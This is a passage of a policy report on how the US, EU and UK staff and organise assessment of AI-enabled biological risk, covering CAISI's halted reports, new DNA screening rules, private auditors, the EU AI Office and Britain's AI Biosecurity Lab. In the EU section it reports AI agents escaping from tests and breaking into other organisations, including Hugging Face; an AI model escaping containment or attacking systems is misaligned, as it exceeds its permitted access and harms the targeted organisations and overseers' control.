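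| June | Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models | Unnamed people, in Hindustan Times |
| August | Members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped | Associated Press, as fact |
| By November | The second director had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director | Associated Press, as fact |
| By November | Officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, in Associated Press |

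The director whom the White House removed in April had been a researcher at Anthropic. Some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason for the removal, but nobody has said so on the record. If they are right, recruitment could become harder. The centre needs people who know how companies build and test models, and most of them have worked at one. They may now wonder whether they could lose the job if their old employer quarrels with the White House.

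The June account suggests that public reporting stopped about two months before Congress began asking about it in August, which is when people often say it ended. The centre seems to have stopped publishing only its judgements of particular models. It went on testing models internally, and in October it joined two security agencies in publishing guidance on AI agents.

The halt was supposed to last while officials carried out the executive order of 2 June on AI and hacking. The White House said in August that it had finished the order's testing framework, but by November the centre had not resumed its reports. Officials may think there is more to do, but outsiders cannot tell because the framework has not been released. The order does not cover biology, but the instruction, as described, applied to the centre's model assessments in general. The public therefore probably lost access to the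 biological results because of an argument about cyber security.

Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied in June that the entire administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. But according to the Journal's sources, some of her colleagues were upset that Cairncross was gaining influence over testing, and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

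In October Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The Force is due to make recommendations on biosecurity and other subjects by about February 2027. It will need the centre, or a similar body, to assess what AI models can do, because Clayton's agencies specialise in finding out who wants a biological weapon.

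### Why a finding needs the right reader

Suppose the centre tests an unreleased model on a laboratory task. Of 60 novices using only the internet, 12 succeed, compared with 21 of 60 using the model. The success rate is 15 percentage points higher with the model (35% versus 20%), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 1 to plus 31 points. Suppose also that, according to a classified paragraph, a hostile group has been failing at the same task. The developer plans to release the model in ten days.

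An adviser without scientific training could easily misread the result. The difference is not statistically significant, so one may tell the President that the test found nothing. Another may say the model makes success 75% more likely and leave out the uncertainty. A good adviser would say that the model probably helps, that the effect could be anywhere from nothing to very large, and that the classified paragraph is a reason to ask the developer for more time. This requires the adviser to understand the trial and be allowed to read the paragraph.

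The people who filled in at the White House could rarely have both read the classified paragraph and understood the trial. The junior fellow did not have the clearance to read the paragraph. The CIA staff presumably did, but they might not have understood the trial, and they could not have discussed the paragraph with the fellow because people with clearance may not share secrets with colleagues who lack it. The person from RAND may have been able to do both, but worked there only part-time.

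Without a permanent specialist, the White House may not notice when test results need an expert's attention. It can borrow an expert from an agency, and in a crisis it surely would, but the results may not make it obvious that there is a crisis. A permanent specialist would also know which virologist to call and which laboratories tend to exaggerate. The centre needs an equivalent person who is senior enough to insist on a meeting, and an acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time for this.

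Steph Guerra of RAND is one of the few people who have worked at both the White House science office and NIST. She recalls in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she was at the White House first. The cuts may or may not have been why she left government. She still advises the government through RAND's published work, but advice from outside is easier to overlook.

None of this guarantees a good decision. A president can listen to an excellent biologist and then do something else.

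### The delayed rules on synthetic DNA

The rules on ordering synthetic DNA are a reasonable test of whether these losses mattered, because the administration set itself a deadline to revise them and missed it. The White House science office issued the first framework for screening orders on 29 April 2024. Scientists with federal money for life sciences could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework by that August. The health department posted a notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, promising an update once the new framework was available. The notice was still up in September 2026.

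Meanwhile, AI executives and biosecurity experts added to the pressure in June by publishing an open letter calling for compulsory screening, and Senator Ossoff (2026) cited the letter when he wrote to Kratsios. The delay also affected suppliers, who had to begin on 13 October, under the existing standard, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, rather than because they resemble something on a list. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

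The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. Suppliers to federally funded scientists must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that the software has not cleared. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

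The timing suggests that the loss of staff may have caused the delay. Biden's officials took about six months to produce the first framework after his executive order of October 2023, while Trump's took eighteen months to replace it. One of the former officials told the Post that the administration had "kneecapped" its ability to make lasting policy. But the two cases differ in several ways. The first framework largely relied on suppliers' own declarations that they complied, whereas the second requires tests, certificates and penalties, which take longer to design and to agree with lawyers and agencies. The White House's claim that it was writing something stronger therefore looks true, but it does little to explain why the White House set a deadline of three months.

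Another explanation is that the subject was not a priority. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* claims that after promising a new framework, officials largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. That would explain the missing policy and, in part, the staffing losses. Politics is also an obstacle. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists limits on jurisdiction and gridlock in Congress among the obstacles to screening policy. More biologists in the White House would not remove either. However, gridlock mainly affects legislation, which this policy did not need.

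Based on what is public, the staffing losses probably lengthened the policy's delay, but low priority looks like the larger cause. The policy is also competent enough to show that the government still had capable people somewhere. The administration's internal records would help to settle the cause of the delay. More biologists would have made a large difference if nobody had written the technical sections, but little if a finished draft sat for a year awaiting a signature.

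Specialists gave the new rules on synthetic DNA what *Science* called "tempered" praise, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* article, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make misuse harder, but warns that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use, and that DNA can be altered without making it from scratch.

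The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. More White House staff alone could not have closed this gap, because the policy is enforced through federal grants. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier.

The new policy also requires NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the software and try to evade it. This work is "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money is certain. NIST will also need people who understand both software and dangerous biology, and CAISI, which is part of the same agency, is looking for them too.

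### Should the centre be closer to the White House?

Critics of the new reporting arrangement fear that officials will alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. They have grounds for this fear, because the White House brought about both the dismissal in April and the halt to publication in June. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks consumer protection, privacy and civil rights suffer as a result. The centre could also face conflicting pressures. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, warned in June that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, but an official responsible for security might prefer the centre to exaggerate the risks.

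There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a biological finding. But when the centre publishes nothing about particular models, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has.

Being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this some support, since Ian Hogarth's direct line to the Prime Minister probably helped his taskforce grow quickly. Staff can also share findings faster when they work near the people who need them. The White House has so few biosecurity specialists left that three officials from the centre would be a real addition, although it is not known whether any of the three is a biologist.

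So far the benefits are mostly hoped for. If Lutnick did invite Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre in April, they have had more than half a year to help it. This may have led Kratsios to support more funding at the July hearing, but Congress decides the budget and has not yet increased it. Meanwhile, the centre has lost a second director. The June memorandum on AI and national security also had a section on AI threats that named security officials but not the centre, so being close to the White House has not reliably brought it influence.

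The centre could advise the White House closely without letting it decide what the centre publishes. Some secrecy is justified, since an attacker could use a detailed biological assessment to choose a model. But the centre could publish a short summary of each assessment, without the hazardous details, within, say, ninety days of the model's release, and give Congress the full version in a classified briefing. Obernolte's bill would be a natural place to require this. A fixed term for the director would also help, because the White House would then have to give a reason for removing one after a few days.

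### Licensed private auditors

If the government cannot keep enough experts, it could let private firms employ them. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends this approach, which builds on an idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the level of safety it wants and license private auditors to enforce it. The auditors would test frontier models and try to break their safeguards, and could impose requirements and fines on developers. NIST and CAISSI would write the technical standards. Because developers would have to pay for the audits, auditors would have steady business and could afford to hire specialists whom the government cannot.

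The best-known danger is that an auditor is lenient with the company that pays it, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The Belfer Center therefore proposes that developers fund the system without choosing their own auditors or paying them directly. It also wants high pay for auditors and limits on their working for companies they have audited. Small developers with less capable models would face lighter requirements, which partly answers Sacks's complaint that complicated rules favour large companies.

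This would be a clear improvement on present arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI both promote independent evaluators, but the companies can limit what the evaluators see or stop using them. Licensed auditors with legal powers would be much harder to dismiss. Clark's company would be subject to the audits and could probably afford them more easily than a smaller rival could, so his involvement is a reason to look carefully at the details, but not to reject the idea.

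The weakness is that the government would still need its own experts to write the biological standard, decide which firms deserve a licence and notice when an auditor's marking scheme is wrong. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director would struggle to do this for several firms at once, and well-paid auditors would compete with it for the same few people. Private auditors would also need security clearances to use intelligence about attackers, so the slow vetting that delays public teams would delay them too.

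A second Belfer report, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), would give the government a larger role. It proposes that the law require biosecurity tests before release and incident reports afterwards, with a federal body such as CAISSI setting the standards. Companies that also arranged independent audits could get tax credits, preference in government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. The report also proposes a dedicated biosecurity team in the health department to coordinate the other agencies. Such a team might survive a change of president better than a White House staff does, but it would be further from the President when a decision was urgent.

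The DNA rules will be an early test of private checking under public supervision. Private screeners will examine DNA orders, and NIST will verify the screeners and try to get dangerous sequences past them. If NIST cannot find the staff or money for this work by October 2027, it is unlikely to manage the harder job of supervising auditors of frontier models.

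## The EU's AI Office: legal powers and contracted expertise

The European Union's AI Office can order a company to cooperate, fine it, and take its model off the European market, whereas AISI and CAISI need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The Office is part of the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law. The Office's powers over general-purpose models come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and took effect on 2 August 2026. But it relies heavily on outside contractors for biology, and most of the relevant secrets belong to national governments.

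### What the Office can make a developer do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Office can use in sequence, backed by fines. The last column of the table lists possible biological uses, not actions the Office has taken.

| Article | Power | Possible use in biology |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Obtain a company's own virology results |
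| 92 | Evaluate a model through an API or its source code, with outside experts if necessary | Put private test questions to the model |
| 93 | Require a company to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require a stronger filter on dangerous requests |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalise a company that hides a dangerous result |

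For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, before it evaluates a model. The usual grounds for an evaluation are that a company's answers under Article 91 were inadequate, or that the Office's panel of independent scientists has formally warned of a serious risk. The Office may also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding. The power to make commitments binding could be the most useful one for biology. If a developer promised to keep a filter in place for two years, for example, the Commission could punish it for removing the filter after six months, whereas an American developer that made the same promise to CAISI would not be legally bound by it.

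These powers do not reach some dangerous models. Recalling an open-weight model achieves little once people have downloaded it. Specialised biological models probably fall outside the rules, since the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Evo 2, a genetic model that worries some American biosecurity groups, was trained with less than a quarter of that.

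### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states developers' duties broadly, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta had not as of May 2026. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more demands for information.

For models with systemic risk, the Code requires signatories to always assess the dangers of loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For CBRN weapons, the company must work out how its model could help someone make or use one, test for this, decide how much risk it will accept, and report to the Office when it releases the model. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too, but the Code makes an exception if the company has searched for qualified ones and found none, which is a real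 possibility in biology.

Under the Code, the company still chooses its own limit for acceptable risk. Much the same is true when AISI tests models against developers' thresholds. But if a limit seems too generous, AISI can only try to persuade the company of that, while the Office can open a case.

### The first demands for information

The Office used Article 91 within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the Office, so his date is probably right. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Neither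 account mentions biology, although a company describing its outside testing may well have to discuss its biological tests.

The Office then turned to AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, including hundreds of OpenAI's agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. The Office was also still analysing the replies to requests it had sent in August, about eleven weeks earlier.

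This is a bad sign for biology, where incidents are harder to notice. A company can complain if an agent attacks its servers, but if a model gives someone excellent advice on growing a dangerous bacterium, there may be no victim for years, and only the developer has a record of the conversation. The Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, which could help if a developer's biologists think their employer has hidden a result.

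The incidents also started an argument about when the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. But The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in Europe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open, and a court may have to settle it.

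If the official is right, the Office may often see a dangerous model later than AISI does. A model that does alarmingly well in a developer's private virology tests has not escaped or affected any market, so the Office might have to wait until the model is released, while AISI could already be testing it at the developer's invitation.

The Commission probably won't impose fines soon. Its closest precedent is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. It opened cases against X, TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. As Christoph argues, early cases can still change how companies behave, but a biological finding may need a response within days.

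### The Office's own staff and its scientific panel

The AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Only one of its six units deals with AI safety, so comparing this total with AISI's staff overstates the Office's relative size. Other units cover robotics, innovation, and AI in health and life science. The Office therefore both promotes and polices AI, much like the British department that houses AISI. Christoph describes the team that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

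The Office hopes to recruit about 40 people for enforcement during 2027 if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. One of the ten technology specialist roles is a "risk-area specialist", who should know about AI and at least one of several dangers, including CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation. The Office could therefore fill all 40 posts without hiring a virologist, whereas AISI advertises specifically for virologists.

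The conditions would also exclude or deter some good candidates. Applicants must be EU citizens with a working knowledge of two EU languages, so a British virologist with three years at AISI cannot apply. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to no more than six. Someone with a permanent university post would be giving up a lot of security. The six-year limit matters less than the short first contract, because many people stay at AISI for less than six years.

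A scientific panel provides independent advice. Its members, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, serve in a personal capacity and include Yoshua Bengio, who also advised Britain's taskforce in 2023. The panel helped write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents. On 23 November, almost four months after the Office gained its powers, the panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on CBRN risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. However, the panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, so a biologist on it has more direct influence than most outside advisers to a government.

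The Commission also has an in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. In October 2025 it announced a collection of outside experts' reports on measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models (JRC, 2025). The reports help with evaluation methods, but the Office still needs people to write virology questions and mark the answers.

### The contract for biological tests

The Office bought this work through a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission divided the tender into six lots, the first of which covers CBRN risks. SamuelK (2025) puts that lot at €1.8 million in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. He works in EU procurement and wrote the post to encourage bids. His figures for the six lots add up to the published total.

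In the contract notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the Office asks a contractor to do most of the work of a team like AISI's. The contractor must hold workshops with the Office on how an attack might happen, and use them to develop scenarios and thresholds. It must then build tests that the Commission will keep private, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure for judging the results. The Office can also order red-teaming and uplift studies when it needs them, and will get regular briefings on new models and incidents.

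A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI Staff's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names the other members as SecureBio, the American non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modelling, CBRN weapons and evaluation engineering. The work lasts three years.

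SecureBio is responsible for the biology. It says it will adapt its existing tests, write new ones where there are gaps, and build software so that the Office can test each model in the same way (SecureBio, 2026). It will also measure how well human experts answer the same questions.

The Office had no biological testing team, and it could hardly have assembled a group this strong faster than by contract. The contract also avoids the citizenship rule, because the Office cannot employ an American biologist but can pay an American non-profit for its work. AISI did something similar with its 2024 tender, for which its parent department, DSIT, offered £950,000, but AISI was also building its own Chem-Bio team at the time.

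Over three years, €1.8 million is €600,000 a year, which would pay for only about four specialists at the British Level 5 rate. They would have to cover four kinds of weapon, and a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues could use much of the budget, so the Office will probably have to rely mainly on question sets and agent tasks.

SecureBio's other customers are a second concern. It has a contract with CAISSI and built a test with AISI, and its *2025 in Review* reports licensing tests to several frontier developers. This is partly a strength, because SecureBio sees more models than any single government does, and a company can hardly dismiss a test that it pays to use. But if SecureBio has misjudged which laboratory steps are hard, the EU, the UK, the US and the developers could all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. SecureBio also earns money from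 companies that its tests may get into trouble. The Office should employ at least one virologist who can read the private questions and disagree with the marking.

### Who holds the secrets

In the EU, intelligence on possible attackers belongs mostly to the member states, whereas in Britain it belongs to the same government as AISI. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each country, and the EU's own intelligence centre depends largely on what national services choose to send it.

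Technical knowledge of biological weapons is also found mainly in national bodies, such as the German army's Institute of Microbiology in Munich. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, an EU agency in Stockholm, has expertise in how infections spread, but no EU body is the technical authority for biological weapons. The Office therefore has no equivalent of the support that Dstl gives AISI.

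Member states also control the clearances that Commission officials need to read information classified as confidential or higher. Each official's own country carries out the checks, so biologists of different nationalities hired on the same day may wait different lengths of time for clearance. The country that supplies a classified report also decides who else may see it. The Office's recruitment call does not list clearance as an eligibility condition, whereas AISI now requires Developed Vetting across its Chem-Bio team. The Office can therefore hire faster, but its new staff may be unable to read the most useful material.

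Suppose French intelligence learns that a hostile group keeps failing at one step in growing a bacterium, and a model already on the market explains that step well. France first has to decide whether to tell the Commission. If it decides to, it has to find an official in Brussels with the clearance to read the warning and enough biology to understand it. SecureBio's staff may know the most about the step, but they probably cannot see the warning.

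### Reasons that can stand in court

Like a British minister worried by an intelligence report, the Commission can telephone a company and ask for a delay. But if it restricts a model or imposes a fine, it must state its reasons, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also show the company its preliminary findings and let the company reply.

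Those courts have dealt with secret evidence before. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on suspicion that he financed terrorism. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that annulled the measure, because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations. The judges accepted that they might sometimes have to keep evidence from the person concerned, but not that the authorities could keep it from the court. In the French example, the Commission would have to win without France's report unless France let the judges see it.

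The Commission's best course is to use intelligence to choose the test and base its decision on the result. The French warning would tell the Office which step to examine. SecureBio could use published science to write questions about that step without knowing why the Office had asked, and the Commission could show the court how the model answered. This should work fairly well, because Article 93 deals with risks from a model and does not require the Commission to name an attacker.

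The company's lawyers would still have a good argument that test results don't prove a model is dangerous. NTI (2026) distinguishes tests of a model's abilities, of its safeguards, and of how much it helps people, and points out that none of them directly measures biological risk, so the Commission would have to argue that a test score implies a danger. Even the large trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out that AI gave novices no benefit. EU judges allow precautionary measures when the science is uncertain, and in 2002 they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed on that basis. But they expect a thorough scientific assessment first, and the Office would need someone who could defend one under hostile questioning.

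A court case could also compromise the test by revealing its questions. The company will want to see the questions and the marking scheme, since it cannot otherwise show that the marking was wrong. The Commission can limit access to a few lawyers and experts, but they will still know the questions afterwards. The Office should therefore keep a second set of questions in reserve, which adds to the cost of a small contract.

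The duty to give reasons is still defensible, because it lets outsiders check the Commission's case. A company facing a large fine will pay excellent virologists to look for errors in that case, whereas AISI's secret advice can be wrong for years without any outsider noticing. The Office could prepare for this scrutiny by borrowing a few weapons specialists from national defence laboratories. The Commission already takes officials on loan from member states, and these specialists would often have a national security clearance and know whom to contact in the French or German government.

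### Sharing results between countries

Virkkunen called for global rules after Anthropic's September disclosure and specifically mentioned biological risks, according to Axadle's *Global AI Rules Urged After Claude Bioweapon Research*. For now, governments mainly cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Christoph reports that they are developing shared approaches to test methods and documentation.

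Smaller institutes probably have the most to gain from using a larger partner's results. There is little public evidence of biological testing by the Japanese and South Korean institutes, and neither country needs to copy AISI's whole Chem-Bio team. A model's ability to correct a failed virology experiment doesn't depend on the country where it is tested, so a Japanese institute could use a larger partner's capability result and spend its own money on checking whether the safeguards work as well in Japanese. It would need one or two biologists who can judge the partner's report.

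Members of the network can share methods much more easily than test questions or detailed findings. The EU's power to fine companies makes sharing findings harder still, because a developer that voluntarily shows AISI an unreleased model may stop doing so if AISI passes the weaknesses it finds to the EU. The AI Act also allows the Commission to share companies' confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality agreement. The network doesn't include China, whose companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. NTI's working group on biological tests includes Chinese evaluators and, although it has no official authority, may be the easier place to agree on what a biological test result means.

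## Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a second body for AI and biology, the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL). It will use frontier models to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Unlike AISI, CAISSI and the EU's AI Office, AIBL does not have the job of judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Public money and company credits

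The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a headline figure of "up to £300mn", which combines cash with the value of services. The lab could not use the services portion for anything else.

| Provider | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Cash for AIBL | £100 million |
| Government | Cash for biological surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens | £65 million |
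| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, model access, technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, possibly access to its models | None given |
| Basecamp Research, a London company | Access to its biological AI models, expertise | None given |

The two government sums make up the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget confirmed the total a few days later. The Treasury lists the £65 million separately from the lab and doesn't name the organisations that will spend it, though the health agencies are obvious candidates.

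Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are giving credits and model access rather than cash. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* blurs this with the claim that £200 million "will be invested" in the lab, although the article below it gets the figures right. A Bloomberg story by Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, appeared in India with all the sums in euros instead of pounds.

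Credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models. The lab cannot use them to pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. OpenAI also sets the price of the credits, so £100 million of them probably costs the company much less than £100 million to provide.

The £100 million of public money is still substantial. It would pay for roughly 800 person-years of work at the package AISI offers a Level 5 recruit, about £123,300 a year. If the lab spent half of it on staff over five years, it could employ about 80 people at that rate, four times the estimated size of AISI's Chem-Bio team in 2025. Neither the Cabinet Office nor the Treasury has said how many years the money has to last.

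Access to the models may be more useful to the lab than the credits. Developers restrict what ordinary users can ask about dual-use biology, and vaccine researchers will often run into those restrictions. OpenAI provides access through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme it launched in May 2026 around GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model available only to some users. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes one track for vetted developers and another for American agencies and allied partners. However, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI already covers the costs of selected users, and non-profit teams can apply. AIBL might therefore have obtained some of this access free without a special agreement.

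### The lab's first work

The Cabinet Office gives AIBL the mission of strengthening British biosecurity "by harnessing frontier AI". Its first two tasks are to improve early detection of emerging biological threats and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures.

The government hasn't explained how the detection will work. One plausible method is to sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from patients and animals, and use software to look for anything unfamiliar or apparently engineered. Nearly all of this material will be harmless, and a system that checked 500 samples a week and wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 260 false alarms a year. UKHSA or the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) would have to investigate each one. Both agencies should therefore help decide how sensitive the system is, because otherwise it could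 raise more alarms than they have time to investigate.

OpenAI's existing partners give some idea of the work on countermeasures. Lawrence Livermore is using GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers to design and evaluate countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is using the model to work against a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine. AI can help scientists choose among candidate designs, but they still have to make and test the candidates and run trials. If AI cuts the design stage from three months to three days and the trials still take a year, the vaccine takes about twelve months instead of fifteen.

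This is presumably why AIBL will also work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which approves medicines in Britain. The lab will help the agency prepare for emergencies and will inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. A regulator that already understands how these medicines are designed can probably decide faster in an emergency. But AIBL will be advising on rules for the kind of product it helps to develop, so the MHRA should also get advice from someone else.

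The lab's mission and first two tasks don't include testing AI models for danger, but some newspapers have attributed that role to it. Hindustan Times lists ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon as one of the lab's two key objectives. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes the lab as identifying risks that could arise as AI systems become more powerful.

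The government has not announced any plan for AIBL to test AI models, although official statements about the lab can easily be read that way. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the lab would help ensure that Britain "leads the world in AI safety and security", and the Cabinet Office expects its research to strengthen resilience to biological risks "including those enabled by advances in AI". The lab could do this without testing models. If someone used AI to make a virus, for example, an early-warning system that caught the outbreak in its first week would reduce the harm whichever model the attacker had used. The government's wording is broad enough for AIBL to take up model testing later.

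### How the work divides with AISI

In the same package, the Treasury gave AISI an additional £120 million to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. That is about two years of AISI's current budget, if the Associated Press's comparison with the American centre is right. The money covers everything AISI studies, including hacking, and the Treasury has not said how much the Chem-Bio team will get.

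AISI tests whether a model could help an attacker, and AIBL uses models to help defenders. Splitting the work this way is sensible because the two jobs need different equipment and timetables, since AISI has to keep up with model releases and a detection system takes years to build. The split also keeps AISI's judgement of a model separate from the work of people who depend on that model every day.

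AIBL and AISI will have to work together constantly. Some of AIBL's tools will be dual-use, so someone should assess them before the lab shares them. AISI's Chem-Bio team is the natural choice because it has studied whether AI agents can rebuild a biological tool from a published paper. In return, AIBL's scientists, who will use powerful models on real problems, may notice an ability that AISI's question sets miss. If a model fixes an experiment that the lab's own virologists couldn't get to work, the lab should tell the Chem-Bio team that week.

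The government has not published any arrangement for AIBL to work with AISI. The Cabinet Office names UKHSA, APHA and Dstl as the lab's partners, but mentions AISI only as an example of a body with technical talent and autonomy. The two probably speak, and AIBL's general commitment to work with public-sector organisations could include AISI. But both would probably benefit from a written agreement, for the same reasons that AISI needs one with Dstl.

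AIBL and AISI will also compete for staff. AIBL will want specialists in biological AI models, whom AISI already has trouble finding. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, welcomes a specialised organisation as a way to ensure that the country has the talent it needs. Over a decade that may be right, since students are more likely to train for a field with two good employers than with one. But the number of specialists will hardly change over the next year or two, and AIBL could recruit them most easily from AISI's small Chem-Bio team. Joint posts and an agreement to lend staff for fixed periods would help.

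### An independent non-profit

AIBL will be an independent, non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. Reid sees a pattern of the government setting up new institutions outside existing departments. But AISI is part of a department, so AIBL will be more independent of ministers than AISI has ever been.

Much depends on rules that the government had not yet published. It does not appear to have named a director, chosen a site, set a starting date or published terms of governance by the start of December 2026. It had promised further details of the advisory committee "in due course". A six-week delay is not unusual for a new body, but the choice of director will affect nearly everything else, including whom the lab can recruit.

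Independence could help AIBL with pay, because a non-profit can in principle set its own salaries, without AISI's technical allowance or its £145,000 ceiling. This freedom may be limited, because the government can attach conditions to a grant, and the Treasury may have to approve AIBL's highest salaries if official statisticians class it as part of the public sector. If AIBL pays more than AISI, AISI will find it harder to recruit.

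The Cabinet Office also wants the lab to have enough autonomy to work as fast as a company. It could hire people without a civil service recruitment campaign and drop a failing project without asking a minister. Speed would matter most in an epidemic, but by then the lab would need working agreements with UKHSA on patient data, and a non-profit may take longer to negotiate these than a government body would.

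The government intends to raise both philanthropic and public money for the lab. Donors who would never give to a government department may well give to a non-profit, and they can pay for speculative work that a minister would find hard to defend. But they can also distort the lab's priorities. A lab that receives £20 million for new vaccines and nothing for sewage testing will tend to focus on vaccines, even if detection would save more lives.

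Classified material is harder for an outside body to handle. A British employer outside government can hold it, but usually needs a government sponsor, approved premises and vetted staff. AIBL has no published vetting rules. It has global ambitions, so it will presumably recruit internationally. If it does, some of its best scientists will not have lived in Britain long enough for Developed Vetting.

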